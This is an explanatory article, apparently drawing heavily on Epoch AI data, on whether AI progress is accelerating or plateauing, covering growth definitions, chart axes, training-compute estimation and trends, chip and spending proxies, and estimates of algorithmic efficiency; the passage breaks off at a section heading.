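# Is AI Progress Accelerating or Plateauing? What Trends in Compute, Model Counts and Capability Scores Can Show

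## What it means for AI progress to speed up, slow down or stop

General-purpose AI systems are computer programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data and then perform many kinds of tasks, such as writing text and software, producing images or operating a computer. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Few people dispute that these systems can do far more today than when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but people disagree about whether the improvement is speeding up, continuing at the same rate or coming to an end.

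The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, treats every course from a plateau to rapid acceleration as plausible for the years to 2030 and reports little agreement on which is most likely. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, most people are debating whether AI has hit a plateau, while people in Silicon Valley are debating whether progress is exponential or faster than exponential. The Indian Express reports that researchers and investors study a single chart from METR, a small nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, for signs that the boom is tapering off or speeding up.

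This disagreement is partly about facts, but it also arises because people use words like "exponential" to mean different things and because the same numbers can look different on charts with different axes.

### How developers make a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units with a number attached to each connection between them. Those numbers are the model's parameters, or weights, and training sets them. During training, the network produces an output for an example, and an algorithm compares it with the wanted output and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This cycle repeats an enormous number of times. Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, gives a worked example of an early language model that represents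 each of the 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary as a row of 1,024 numbers.

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model gains general knowledge from billions or trillions of examples, a process that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then prepares it for use. One post-training method, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. People can judge the outputs or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check can. Training compute is all the computation used in these stages. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions or do tasks, and it takes additional compute.

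Since September 2024 developers have also released reasoning models, which they train, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until somebody grinds it and sits dry until somebody drowns it. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube", with a confident explanation. A reasoning model worked through a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, then answered "coffee bean". The extra steps use compute, so a reasoning model's performance depends partly on how much its operator allows for each answer. One model can therefore have several scores, which complicates any measurement of pace.

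A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. "Frontier model" is a looser term. Some writers use it for the most capable current models, others for the ones trained with the most compute. Epoch AI's *AI Models*, a database of more than 3,500 models, uses the second meaning and defines a frontier model as one that was in the top 10 by training compute when it came out. That threshold rises as developers train larger models. The database's "large-scale" category has a fixed threshold of 10^23 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers). As computing gets cheaper, a growing number of models will pass a fixed threshold, even if the best ones have stopped improving.

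### Level, growth and acceleration

The level of a quantity is how much of it there is at a given moment. Its growth is how much the level changes over a period, in units or as a percentage. Acceleration is an increase in growth. For example, a car moving at a constant 150 km/h is fast but not accelerating.

With a car there is only one natural way to express speed. With a growing quantity there are two, and they can disagree. Suppose someone measures two quantities once a year:

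| Year | Series A | Increase | Growth rate | Series B | Increase | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | | 1 | | |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 100% | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 100% | 4 | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 100% | 7 | 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 100% | 11 | 4 | 57% |

Series A grows exponentially, so it gains more units every year while its percentage growth rate stays the same. Series B also gains more units every year, but its percentage growth rate falls from year 3 on. An observer could therefore correctly report a speed-up in Series B based on the yearly increases, or a slowdown based on the percentages.

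Doubling time expresses a growth rate as a length of time. If a quantity grows at rate g per year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. Series A doubles every year throughout. The doubling time of Series B is one year at first, about 1.24 years at the 75% rate and about 1.53 years at the 57% rate. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* defines acceleration strictly, as growth in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. By that definition, Series A does not accelerate, and neither does Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. The series 1, 2, 6, 24 does accelerate, because its growth rate rises from 100% to 200% to 300% and its doubling time falls from a year to about seven and a half months and then to six months.

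A one-time jump is easy to mistake for acceleration. In the yearly series 1, 2, 4, 16, 32, 64, the quantity doubles every year except one, when it quadruples. After the jump, it stays at twice the level of the old trend (64 in the last year instead of 32), but it grows no faster than before.

Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models* distinguishes three departures from simple exponential growth: a higher growth rate after some date, a discontinuous break in the trend, and hyperbolic growth, in which doubling times shrink so quickly that the curve approaches infinity at a finite date.

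### What a straight line means

On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal amounts, so a straight line means the same increase every year. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 500 to 1,000. A straight line on a logarithmic axis means that the growth rate and doubling time are constant.

The shape of Series B depends on the axis. On a linear axis, it gets steeper throughout. On a logarithmic axis, it rises in a straight line for two years and then more slowly, because its values counted in doublings are 0, 1, 2, 2.8 and 3.5.

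The choice of axis also changes what "exponential" means. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of METR's task lengths before fitting any trend, so a straight line in that analysis means exponential growth in minutes. Analysts could describe that same trend as either "steady" or "exponential". An exponential curve on the logged scale would mean double-exponential growth in minutes, with a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

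Logarithmic charts also make differences that are large in practice look small. The line for something that quadruples every year is about a quarter steeper than the line for something that triples, which is easy to miss over a short stretch. Todd makes this point with AI companies' revenue, which looks like a straight line on a logarithmic chart even though its yearly growth factors vary.

Percentage growth is meaningful only for quantities with a true zero, such as dollars, minutes and FLOP. Many capability indices lack one because their makers choose the zero for convenience. If an index goes from 100 to 110 to 120, its growth rate falls from 10% to 9%. Subtracting 90 from every value changes nothing about the models, but the series becomes 10, 20, 30, and its growth rate falls from 100% to 50%. The increases are 10 points in both versions, so points per year is the only sensible measure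 of pace on such an index. Even then, equal increases in points don't necessarily mean equal increases in ability. Similarly, we can't tell from exam marks alone whether a student who moves from 40% to 50% has improved as much as one who moves from 85% to 95%.

### The S-curve

Many things grow quickly at first and then level off as they approach a limit. The standard description of this pattern is the logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and has a ceiling of 100, and the ratio of its current value to the amount remaining doubles each year. Its yearly values are roughly 1, 2.0, 3.9, 7.5, 13.9, 24.4, 39.3, 56.4, 72.1 and 83.8. Pure doubling would give 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and so on. After three years the two series differ by less than 7%, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide.

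It is also hard to estimate the ceiling from the early values. Raising the ceiling from 100 to 1,000 only raises the value after three years from 7.5 to 7.9. A run of exponential growth therefore doesn't prove that growth will continue, and we can't tell when it will end just from knowing that exponential growth always ends eventually.

On a linear axis, this S-curve appears to accelerate until it reaches 50, between the sixth and seventh years, but its percentage growth falls from the start. The ceiling may come from the test, since scores cannot exceed 100% and must level off however able the models become. The logistic curve is also usually used to relate a model's ability to its score.

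### Inputs, activity and outputs

People cite three kinds of indicators. Inputs are the compute, money and data that developers put into AI, and how efficiently they use the compute. Activity is how much developers publish, usually measured by counting models. Outputs are what the systems can do, judged by test scores, indices, task lengths and real work.

Trends in compute and spending show how much developers are putting into AI and whether they can keep doing so. They can also give early warning of a change in progress, since developers spend the money before the model is finished. But they don't show how much capability improves as a result. Investment reflects expectations, and spending may rise only because chips cost more. Measures of efficiency partly fill this gap. One model is more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with less compute. However, performance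 is judged from test results, so flaws in the tests also affect estimates of efficiency.

Arguments about self-reinforcing progress also depend on how inputs turn into outputs. If AI systems help with AI research, outputs feed back into inputs. Forethought points out that this loop produces acceleration, with each doubling of outputs taking less time than the last, only if outputs double more than once each time cumulative inputs double. If they double exactly once, growth is exponential at a constant rate, and if they double less than once, each doubling takes longer than the last.

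Model counts reflect how many groups are working and how often they release, but they show very little about improvement. If a developer's best model gains 12 points on some index over a year, the developer can release that gain as one model or as twelve, so the count can differ twelvefold at the same pace of improvement. Frequent releases can also distort output charts by adding points to the steep part of the line. Epoch AI guards against this in one version of its data by drawing a line between successive record-holders and reading off a value for every day.

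Outputs are the most direct evidence of whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, but each kind has its own weakness. A benchmark score allows a direct comparison on identical tasks, but it is informative only when models score well above the floor and well below the ceiling. Scores can also rise because the test questions were in the training data. An index that combines many benchmarks covers a longer stretch of progress, but its unit depends on statistical assumptions. Task length, the time a skilled person needs for work that a model can complete, has a natural unit and a true zero. It suits AI agents (systems that use tools and act over many steps with little supervision) better than an exam mark does, but it describes only the kinds of task in the test set.

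Most people ultimately care about the real work AI does. Evidence of this includes researchers' productivity and revenue from customers. Todd favours revenue because it is hard to game. But both measures also depend on prices, habits and how fast firms adopt new tools, so they can surge years after a capability arrives or stay flat while it grows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the related problem that test results do not reliably predict usefulness in practice.

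### What would count as each verdict

For an output measure on a stated scale, the four verdicts come down to this:

| Verdict | Judged by amounts | Judged by ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | Each year's increase is larger than the last | Doubling time shortens |
| Steady | Equal increases | Constant doubling time |
| Slowing | Increases shrink but stay above zero | Doubling time lengthens |
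| Stopped (plateau) | Increases near zero | Growth rate near zero |

The first three rows can lead to different conclusions about the same data, as they did for Series B. The last row, a plateau, doesn't depend on the choice of scale, because a flat line is flat on either axis. A plateau is also a much stronger claim than a slowdown. If a doubling time lengthens from six months to twelve, progress has slowed sharply, but the quantity still grows eightfold in three years instead of 64-fold.

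An observer also needs a measure that could have registered the change. A score near 100% will stay flat even if ability keeps improving, and switching to an easier test can raise scores sharply even if progress has not accelerated. The change has to last beyond a single model. Todd notes that one unusually large increase in training compute can bring future gains forward without any lasting change of pace, and an observer cannot tell that apart from acceleration on a chart until the next few models arrive. Formal tests for a change in a trend line's slope also need enough data points on both sides of the supposed change.

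Models can improve quickly in mathematics and slowly at household robotics, so a claim about progress in AI as a whole needs measures from more than one field. When trends differ between fields, an accurate claim specifies the field as well as the scale.

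## Training compute: how it is estimated and how fast it grows

Training compute has the longest record of any input to AI development, and it has tracked results fairly well. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade ending in 2024 to greater scale. But most developers of leading models now do not disclose how much compute they use for training, so the most important points on a chart of training compute are outsiders' estimates.

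### Two ways to estimate it

One method counts the operations. For every token, a language model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so producing an output takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, in which the algorithm works out how to adjust each parameter, and the backward pass takes about twice as much work as the forward one. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

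training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 after training its roughly 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the value in Epoch AI's list of notable models.

Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count toward the compute estimate. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 235 billion parameters in the calculation would give a figure almost eleven times too high and wrongly suggest that the model took more compute than Llama 3.1 405B.

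The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that a run achieves. Runs fall short of the peak because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for data from other chips. Large runs typically reach 30–50%, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind its model database. One example there is ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI developed in 2020. OpenAI reported using about 2,500 days of V100 chip time. Each V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the total would be 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP at 30% utilisation or 1.35 × 10^22 at 50%. The 16-bit figure is also an assumption, because OpenAI didn't say which number format it used. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the details, because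 the hardware method usually requires guessing the utilisation.

### How wrong the estimates can be

When a developer publishes the main inputs, Epoch AI labels its estimate of training compute "confident", meaning that it has a 90% probability of being accurate within a factor of 3. Even one missing detail can make an estimate much less certain. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model for a week on one V100 GPU but did not report the number format, which alone could change the estimate by a factor of 4.

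If a developer discloses nothing, analysts must guess the inputs to either formula, and their errors multiply. An analyst who overestimates both the parameters and the tokens by a factor of 3 will overestimate compute by a factor of 9. Errors in the number of chips and the length of the run multiply in the same way. Epoch AI labels such estimates "speculative" and gives them a 90% interval that extends by a factor of about 31 in each direction.

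GPT-4 is one of these. Epoch AI's figure of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and the training time. Taken literally, the interval runs from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so its lower end is below Google's PaLM of 2022 and its upper end is above every other model on the list. (The label describes the least certain of three recorded values, which are compute, parameters and dataset size, so the compute figure may be better than this.)

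When a developer does not disclose a model's training compute, a fallback is to infer it from benchmark scores. Epoch AI fits a curve of score against compute for models with known compute, then uses it to estimate the compute that would produce the undisclosed model's scores. These estimates are risky as evidence about the pace of progress. If a model scores well because its developer found better methods, the procedure will overestimate its compute. Epoch AI advises leaving these estimates out of any study of how benchmarks relate to compute.

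Errors of this size matter much less over long periods than short ones. Suppose the compute estimate for one of two models is off by a factor of 10. If the models are 15 years apart, the implied annual growth factor is off by only 17%. If they are two years apart, it is off by a factor of 3.2, and true growth of 5x a year could look like anything from 1.6x to 16x.

### Growth rates and the samples behind them

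Epoch AI has published many growth rates, which differ mainly because they cover different models and dates. Epoch AI calls a model "notable" if it set a record on a recognised benchmark, has more than 1,000 citations, was historically important or became widely used. The frontier rows use the top-10 definition, except the last, which uses the top 5.

| Sample | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time |
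|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7–4.6x | 5.9 months |
| Notable models | Feb 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x | 1.5–11.8x | 5.6 months |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9–5.7x | 5.0 months |
| Frontier models | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6–4.9x | 5.8 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4–12.2x | 3.7 months |
| Frontier language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1–7.3x | 5.2 months |
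| Frontier language models (top 5) | Since 2020 | 5x | 4–6x | 5.2 months |

A newer fit to 428 notable models, with data to September 2025, produced the most quoted figure for growth in training compute, 4.4x a year since 2010. Epoch AI gives that number in its headline and 4.7x (4.3–5.2x) in the regression results below it, but the difference matters little in practice. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, gives a rate of about 5x a year for frontier language models.

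The 9.5x rate is an outlier, which Epoch AI attributes to language models catching up with the largest models of other kinds. Language models started small and grew quickly until around 2020, when the largest of them became the largest models of any kind. After that, they could grow only as fast as the frontier.

The estimated growth rate also depends on the start date. Training compute for frontier models released between 2010 and June 2020 grew by 6.9x a year, while the rate after 2018 is 4.2x. Epoch AI considers the evidence for a slowdown strong but is much less sure of its timing and size. Its 80% interval for the date runs from October 2016 to August 2019, and allowing the fitted line to jump at the break raises the later rate to 4.8x. Epoch AI also excluded two outliers, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, Go-playing systems from 2017 that spent most of their compute on simulated games.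 Including them lowers growth after 2018 to 3.3x. Epoch AI seems to have revised its estimates since then, because its newer list puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, a tenth of the value for a Google translation model from the year before, and at that level neither Go system would be an outlier.

One possible cause of the slowdown, which Epoch AI suggests tentatively, is that researchers before 2018 were using far less compute than they could have. Once they saw that larger networks worked better, they could scale up quickly on small clusters of chips, but runs above about 10^22 FLOP required large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build. The slowdown came before GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so models can still improve greatly when compute grows more slowly.

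Growth of 4–5x a year also fits the models that have set compute records since then. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. From there, growth of 4x a year would have reached 1 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, and growth of 5x would have reached 3 × 10^25. The estimate for GPT-4, which came out that month, is between the two. By July 2025, the same rates would have reached about 4 × 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. xAI released Grok 4 that month, and its estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP is closer to the figure for 4x growth.

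### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

In the hardware formula, compute rises only if one of the factors does. For frontier models since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips per run grew 1.69x a year, the length of runs 1.53x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Utilisation may also have improved slightly, by about 1.1x a year, but only 22 models had usable figures.

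Runs can't keep getting longer, because waiting has a benefit. A developer that starts a run later can use better chips and better training methods. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve by 3x a year and that chip performance per dollar improves by 1.35x, so the same budget buys about 4.05 times as much effective compute (training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) with each year of delay. Suppose the model has to be ready on a fixed date and the run lasts L years. If the developer commits to the chips and methods available at the start, the effective compute of the run is proportional to

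L × 4.05^(−L)

This is largest when L = 1 / ln 4.05, or about 0.71 years, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate of 8.6 months (90% interval 6.1 to 14.2). By the same formula, a 12-month run loses only 6% relative to the optimum, while an 18-month run loses 30%. Developers can also add new chips during a run, which weakens the assumption that they can use only the chips they started with.

Training time for frontier language models has grown by about 1.4x a year since 2020. At that rate it would reach its limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Without longer runs, growth in training compute would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x, and the doubling time would lengthen from 5.2 months to 6.5. Epoch AI's unfinished draft *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives a lower figure of 2.4x a year for growth in the computing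 power behind frontier runs, excluding their length, which is a doubling time of nine and a half months. Either rate would be a real slowdown on a ratio scale, but compute would still be growing very fast. Developers could make up some of the difference by building clusters faster or spreading one run over several clusters.

### Did scaling stop working in 2024?

In late 2024, several news outlets reported that leading developers were getting smaller gains than they had expected from larger pre-training runs. OpenAI's release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to support these reports. The model used an estimated ten times the training compute of GPT-4, but many users found it underwhelming for its price. According to the notes in *GPT 4.5*, it cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and 10 times as much per output token. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5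 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that it was likely the first GPT model with less training compute than its immediate predecessor. One possible explanation is that OpenAI had tried a much bigger model, found it wasn't worth the money and given up on scale.

Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 Ultra set the training compute record in December 2023, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and no 2024 model in Epoch AI's list exceeds it. In February 2025 xAI released Grok 3, at an estimated 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That sevenfold rise in just over 14 months is equivalent to 5x a year, which put the record back on its trend. GPT-3 had also held the record for more than 14 months, from May 2020 to August 2021. Because records come in jumps, a year without a new one is weak evidence that growth has slowed.

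*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* examines whether GPT-4.5 underperformed for its compute, using Meta's Llama 3 family for comparison. Meta released eight of these models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months, so differences in their scores should mostly reflect compute and not better methods. Extrapolating from the relationship between compute and scores in that family, the analysis finds that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 at least as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would predict. This is only moderate evidence against the idea that pre-training had stopped working, because OpenAI had almost two years between the two models to improve its methods, and those improvements should have raised GPT-4.5's scores well above what compute alone would predict.

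Part of the disappointment may also come from expecting too much of a tenfold increase in compute. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) points out that better capabilities require exponential increases in computing power. If each tenfold increase yields roughly the same improvement, each improvement requires ten times as much compute as the last, even when scaling works as it always has. GPT-4.5 was also harder to engineer. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said no single cluster had enough compute for it, so OpenAI had to train it across several.

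Epoch AI's explanation for GPT-5 is that OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. Similarly, *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* says that most frontier models had been smaller than GPT-4 because researchers had found much cheaper ways to improve performance in other parts of the training process. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any other model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made. So there is fairly good evidence that the size of the largest run had become a poor guide to which model was best, but only weak evidence that bigger pre-training runs had stopped helping.

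### What a largest-run series leaves out

A series of largest runs tracks compute well when developers put most of it into pre-training one big model, but less well once they move compute into reinforcement learning. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens relies on the size of the training dataset, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own attempts at each problem, which can take much of the compute. The number of attempts can't be worked out from the dataset size, and developers rarely publish it. Epoch AI's database also has a separate column for fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, so the main figure may leave out some later training.

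In early 2025, training a model to reason added a modest amount of compute, at least where public estimates exist. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP for V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and 4.0 × 10^24 in total for R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on it. The extra training therefore added less than a fifth. There is no comparable public figure for GPT-5.

Experiments are another large omission. For models up to about 2023, Cottier and colleagues estimated that development took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final training run. By 2024, according to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's compute went to experiments, and the rest went to training runs and serving users. If a developer doubles its total compute and uses all the increase for experiments and reinforcement learning on a smaller model, the largest-run series will show no growth.

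### The missing estimates for 2026

In September 2026, 14 months after Grok 4 came out, Epoch AI's online summary of findings still listed it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If growth had continued at 4–5x a year, the largest run by November 2026 would have been about 3 to 4 × 10^27 FLOP. No documented public estimate shows whether anyone has completed a run of that size.

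Epoch AI's analysis of notable models drops any model without a compute estimate, which by 2025 excluded much of the frontier. The sample includes GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 but not GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. It also includes Chinese models with published details, such as Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5, at 3 to 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP each. Dropping the largest models while keeping smaller ones lowers the average and bends the fitted line downwards, even if every developer is training larger models than before.

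The published rate of 5x a year can't settle the matter either, because it averages over the whole period since 2020. If compute grew by 5x a year for five and a half years and then by only 2.5x over the next year, the average would still be about 4.5x a year, within Epoch AI's interval of 4–6x. A large slowdown or acceleration in 2026 could therefore stay invisible for some time.

### Chips, data centres and spending

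Analysts use chips and data centers as proxies for training compute because they are harder to hide than training runs. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had delivered about 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025.

New capacity is still growing quickly, but more slowly than just after ChatGPT's release. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly 6x in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, shows up in its sales. Shipments of Google's chips, which Broadcom supplies, show no such slowdown. In a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Venkat Somala and Josh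 You estimate that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, twice the computing power it shipped the quarter before.

The largest single sites have grown faster than total supply. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the record for computing capacity at one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year. The record for electrical power has doubled every ten months, more slowly because chips now do more work per watt. The largest site is currently Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents and is owned by SpaceXAI, the company that released Grok 4 as xAI. Growth may slow after this. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, and if no other site gets there first, the doubling time would lengthen to almost 11 months.

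Site capacity can show whether an on-trend training run was possible in 2026. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 30% utilisation, 1.5 million of them would complete about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, which is within the range that the trend implies for November 2026. One location therefore had enough hardware for such a run, but no public evidence shows that SpaceXAI used the whole site to train one model. Data centres are also used to answer users' questions.

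Spending figures cover more developers but mix in even more uses. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the chips and energy for a frontier training run grew by 2.4x a year between 2016 and 2023, and *Trends in AI* now puts growth in training costs at 3.5x a year. A run costs much less than the hardware it uses, because the chips remain useful for years. GPT-4's final run used up about $40 million worth of hardware and energy, while the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. Capital spending therefore jumps well before training costs do, and part of it pays for work other than training.

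Spending by individual AI companies is more relevant to training compute. Josh You estimates in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. He estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Chip performance per dollar has also improved by 49% a year since 2023. If the computing power these companies get per dollar has improved at the same rate, Anthropic's computing capacity has grown by about 6x a year and OpenAI's by about 4.5x. These rates are close to the 5x trend in training compute, although the budgets also cover experiments and customers' use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a more direct estimate of how much compute five leading developers have, which may become the best replacement for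 the series on the largest training runs.

None of these substitutes shows a plateau, but they do suggest a limit on how long training compute can keep growing at its historical rate. Even after excluding the contribution from longer runs, growth of 5x a year requires the computing power behind the largest run to grow 3.6x a year, while new chip capacity grows 2.5x. The largest run's share of the world's chips would have to rise by about 40% a year to cover the difference. That is possible for now because, according to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers. They could take a much larger share within a few years, but after that their growth would depend on how fast the whole industry can add chips. AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet,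 Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so a faster build-out would increasingly require borrowing or outside investment.

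## Why compute alone does not set the pace: algorithmic efficiency and inference

Slower growth in training compute doesn't necessarily slow progress, because developers also learn to get more out of each FLOP. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. From that comparison, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given score has fallen by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. This is usually called algorithmic efficiency, although part of the gain comes from better training data.

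### Effective compute

Suppose training compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 15x. If compute growth drops to 3x while efficiency growth rises to 6x, effective compute grows 18x. The doubling time of training compute lengthens from 5.2 months to 7.6, but the doubling time of effective compute shortens from 3.1 months to 2.9. Someone who looked only at training compute would report a slowdown, even though effective compute was growing slightly faster than before.

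### How researchers estimate efficiency

The simplest method is to pick a score and track how much compute models needed to reach it over time. An analyst lists the models that reached the score in order of release, keeps each one that took less compute than all the earlier ones, and fits a line to their compute on a logarithmic axis. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training compute and performed better. At that pace, the compute needed to match the older model would fall about 40-fold in a year.

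With so few models per line, the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would imply an efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a statistical model instead. They put language models on a single capability scale, based on scores from many benchmarks, and assumed that

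capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the software. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, the models shared the same algorithms and data, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for frontier models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. Matching that yearly gain with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute, so efficiency grew about 6x a year.

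That figure depends heavily on k, which came from only four models per family. The Llama 2 models gave a k of 0.20 and efficiency growth of 4x, while the Llama 3.1 models gave 0.12 and 20x. If compute buys less capability, better software has to explain more of the improvement. Across the families, the plausible range was 1x to 50x. Ho and colleagues also tried other methods on the same collection of scores:

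| Method | Yearly efficiency growth | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from three Llama families | 6x | 1–50x |
| k from all models with compute estimates | 2.7x | 1.1–6.5x |
| Single regression on compute and release date | 20x | 7–40x |
| Direct comparison of similarly capable models | 10x (median) | 2–400x |

The 2.7x estimate is probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so when a line is fitted through all of them, some of the gains from software get attributed to compute. The regression is meant to separate the two, but it can't do so reliably when they rise together.

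The equation also shows why a change in effective compute growth can be hard to see in test results. With k at 0.168, an increase in growth from 15x to 18x a year would raise the yearly capability gain only from about 0.45 to 0.49 units.

### Why the estimates run from 3x to 60x

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, gives the best-known older estimate, about 3x a year. It covers 2012 to 2023 and leaves out post-training, so it misses most of the gains from reasoning models. It also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

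At the other extreme is *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher fitted a line for each of a dozen score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, using models released between 2023 and 2025. The slopes ranged from 2x to about 30,000x a year. Their median was 16x, and an average using Scher's subjective weights was close to 60x.

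These figures are so high partly because Scher measured catch-up, or how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls once someone has reached it. Catching up is easier than getting there first because followers know the goal is possible and can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT for 3% of the training compute. If analysts count only the small model's compute, that looks like an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold, even though the small model could not have existed without the large one. Catch-up rates are therefore more useful for predicting how quickly a capability will spread than for predicting how quickly the best models will improve.

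Some commenters on the post objected that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the tests, and that some of the starting models, such as Grok 3, had used unusually large amounts of compute for their performance. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. Scher and one critic made fairly similar predictions of how much the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall in the year to September 2026. Scher predicted a 20-fold fall, and the critic predicted about 13-fold.

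Epoch AI reviewed these estimates, and its best guess is that efficiency grows 10x a year including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. That uncertainty is larger than any change in compute growth now under discussion. If training runs stop getting longer and compute growth falls from 5x a year to 3.6x, efficiency growth would only have to rise from 3x to about 4.2x to make up the difference. Current methods could not reliably detect or rule out such a rise.

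### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

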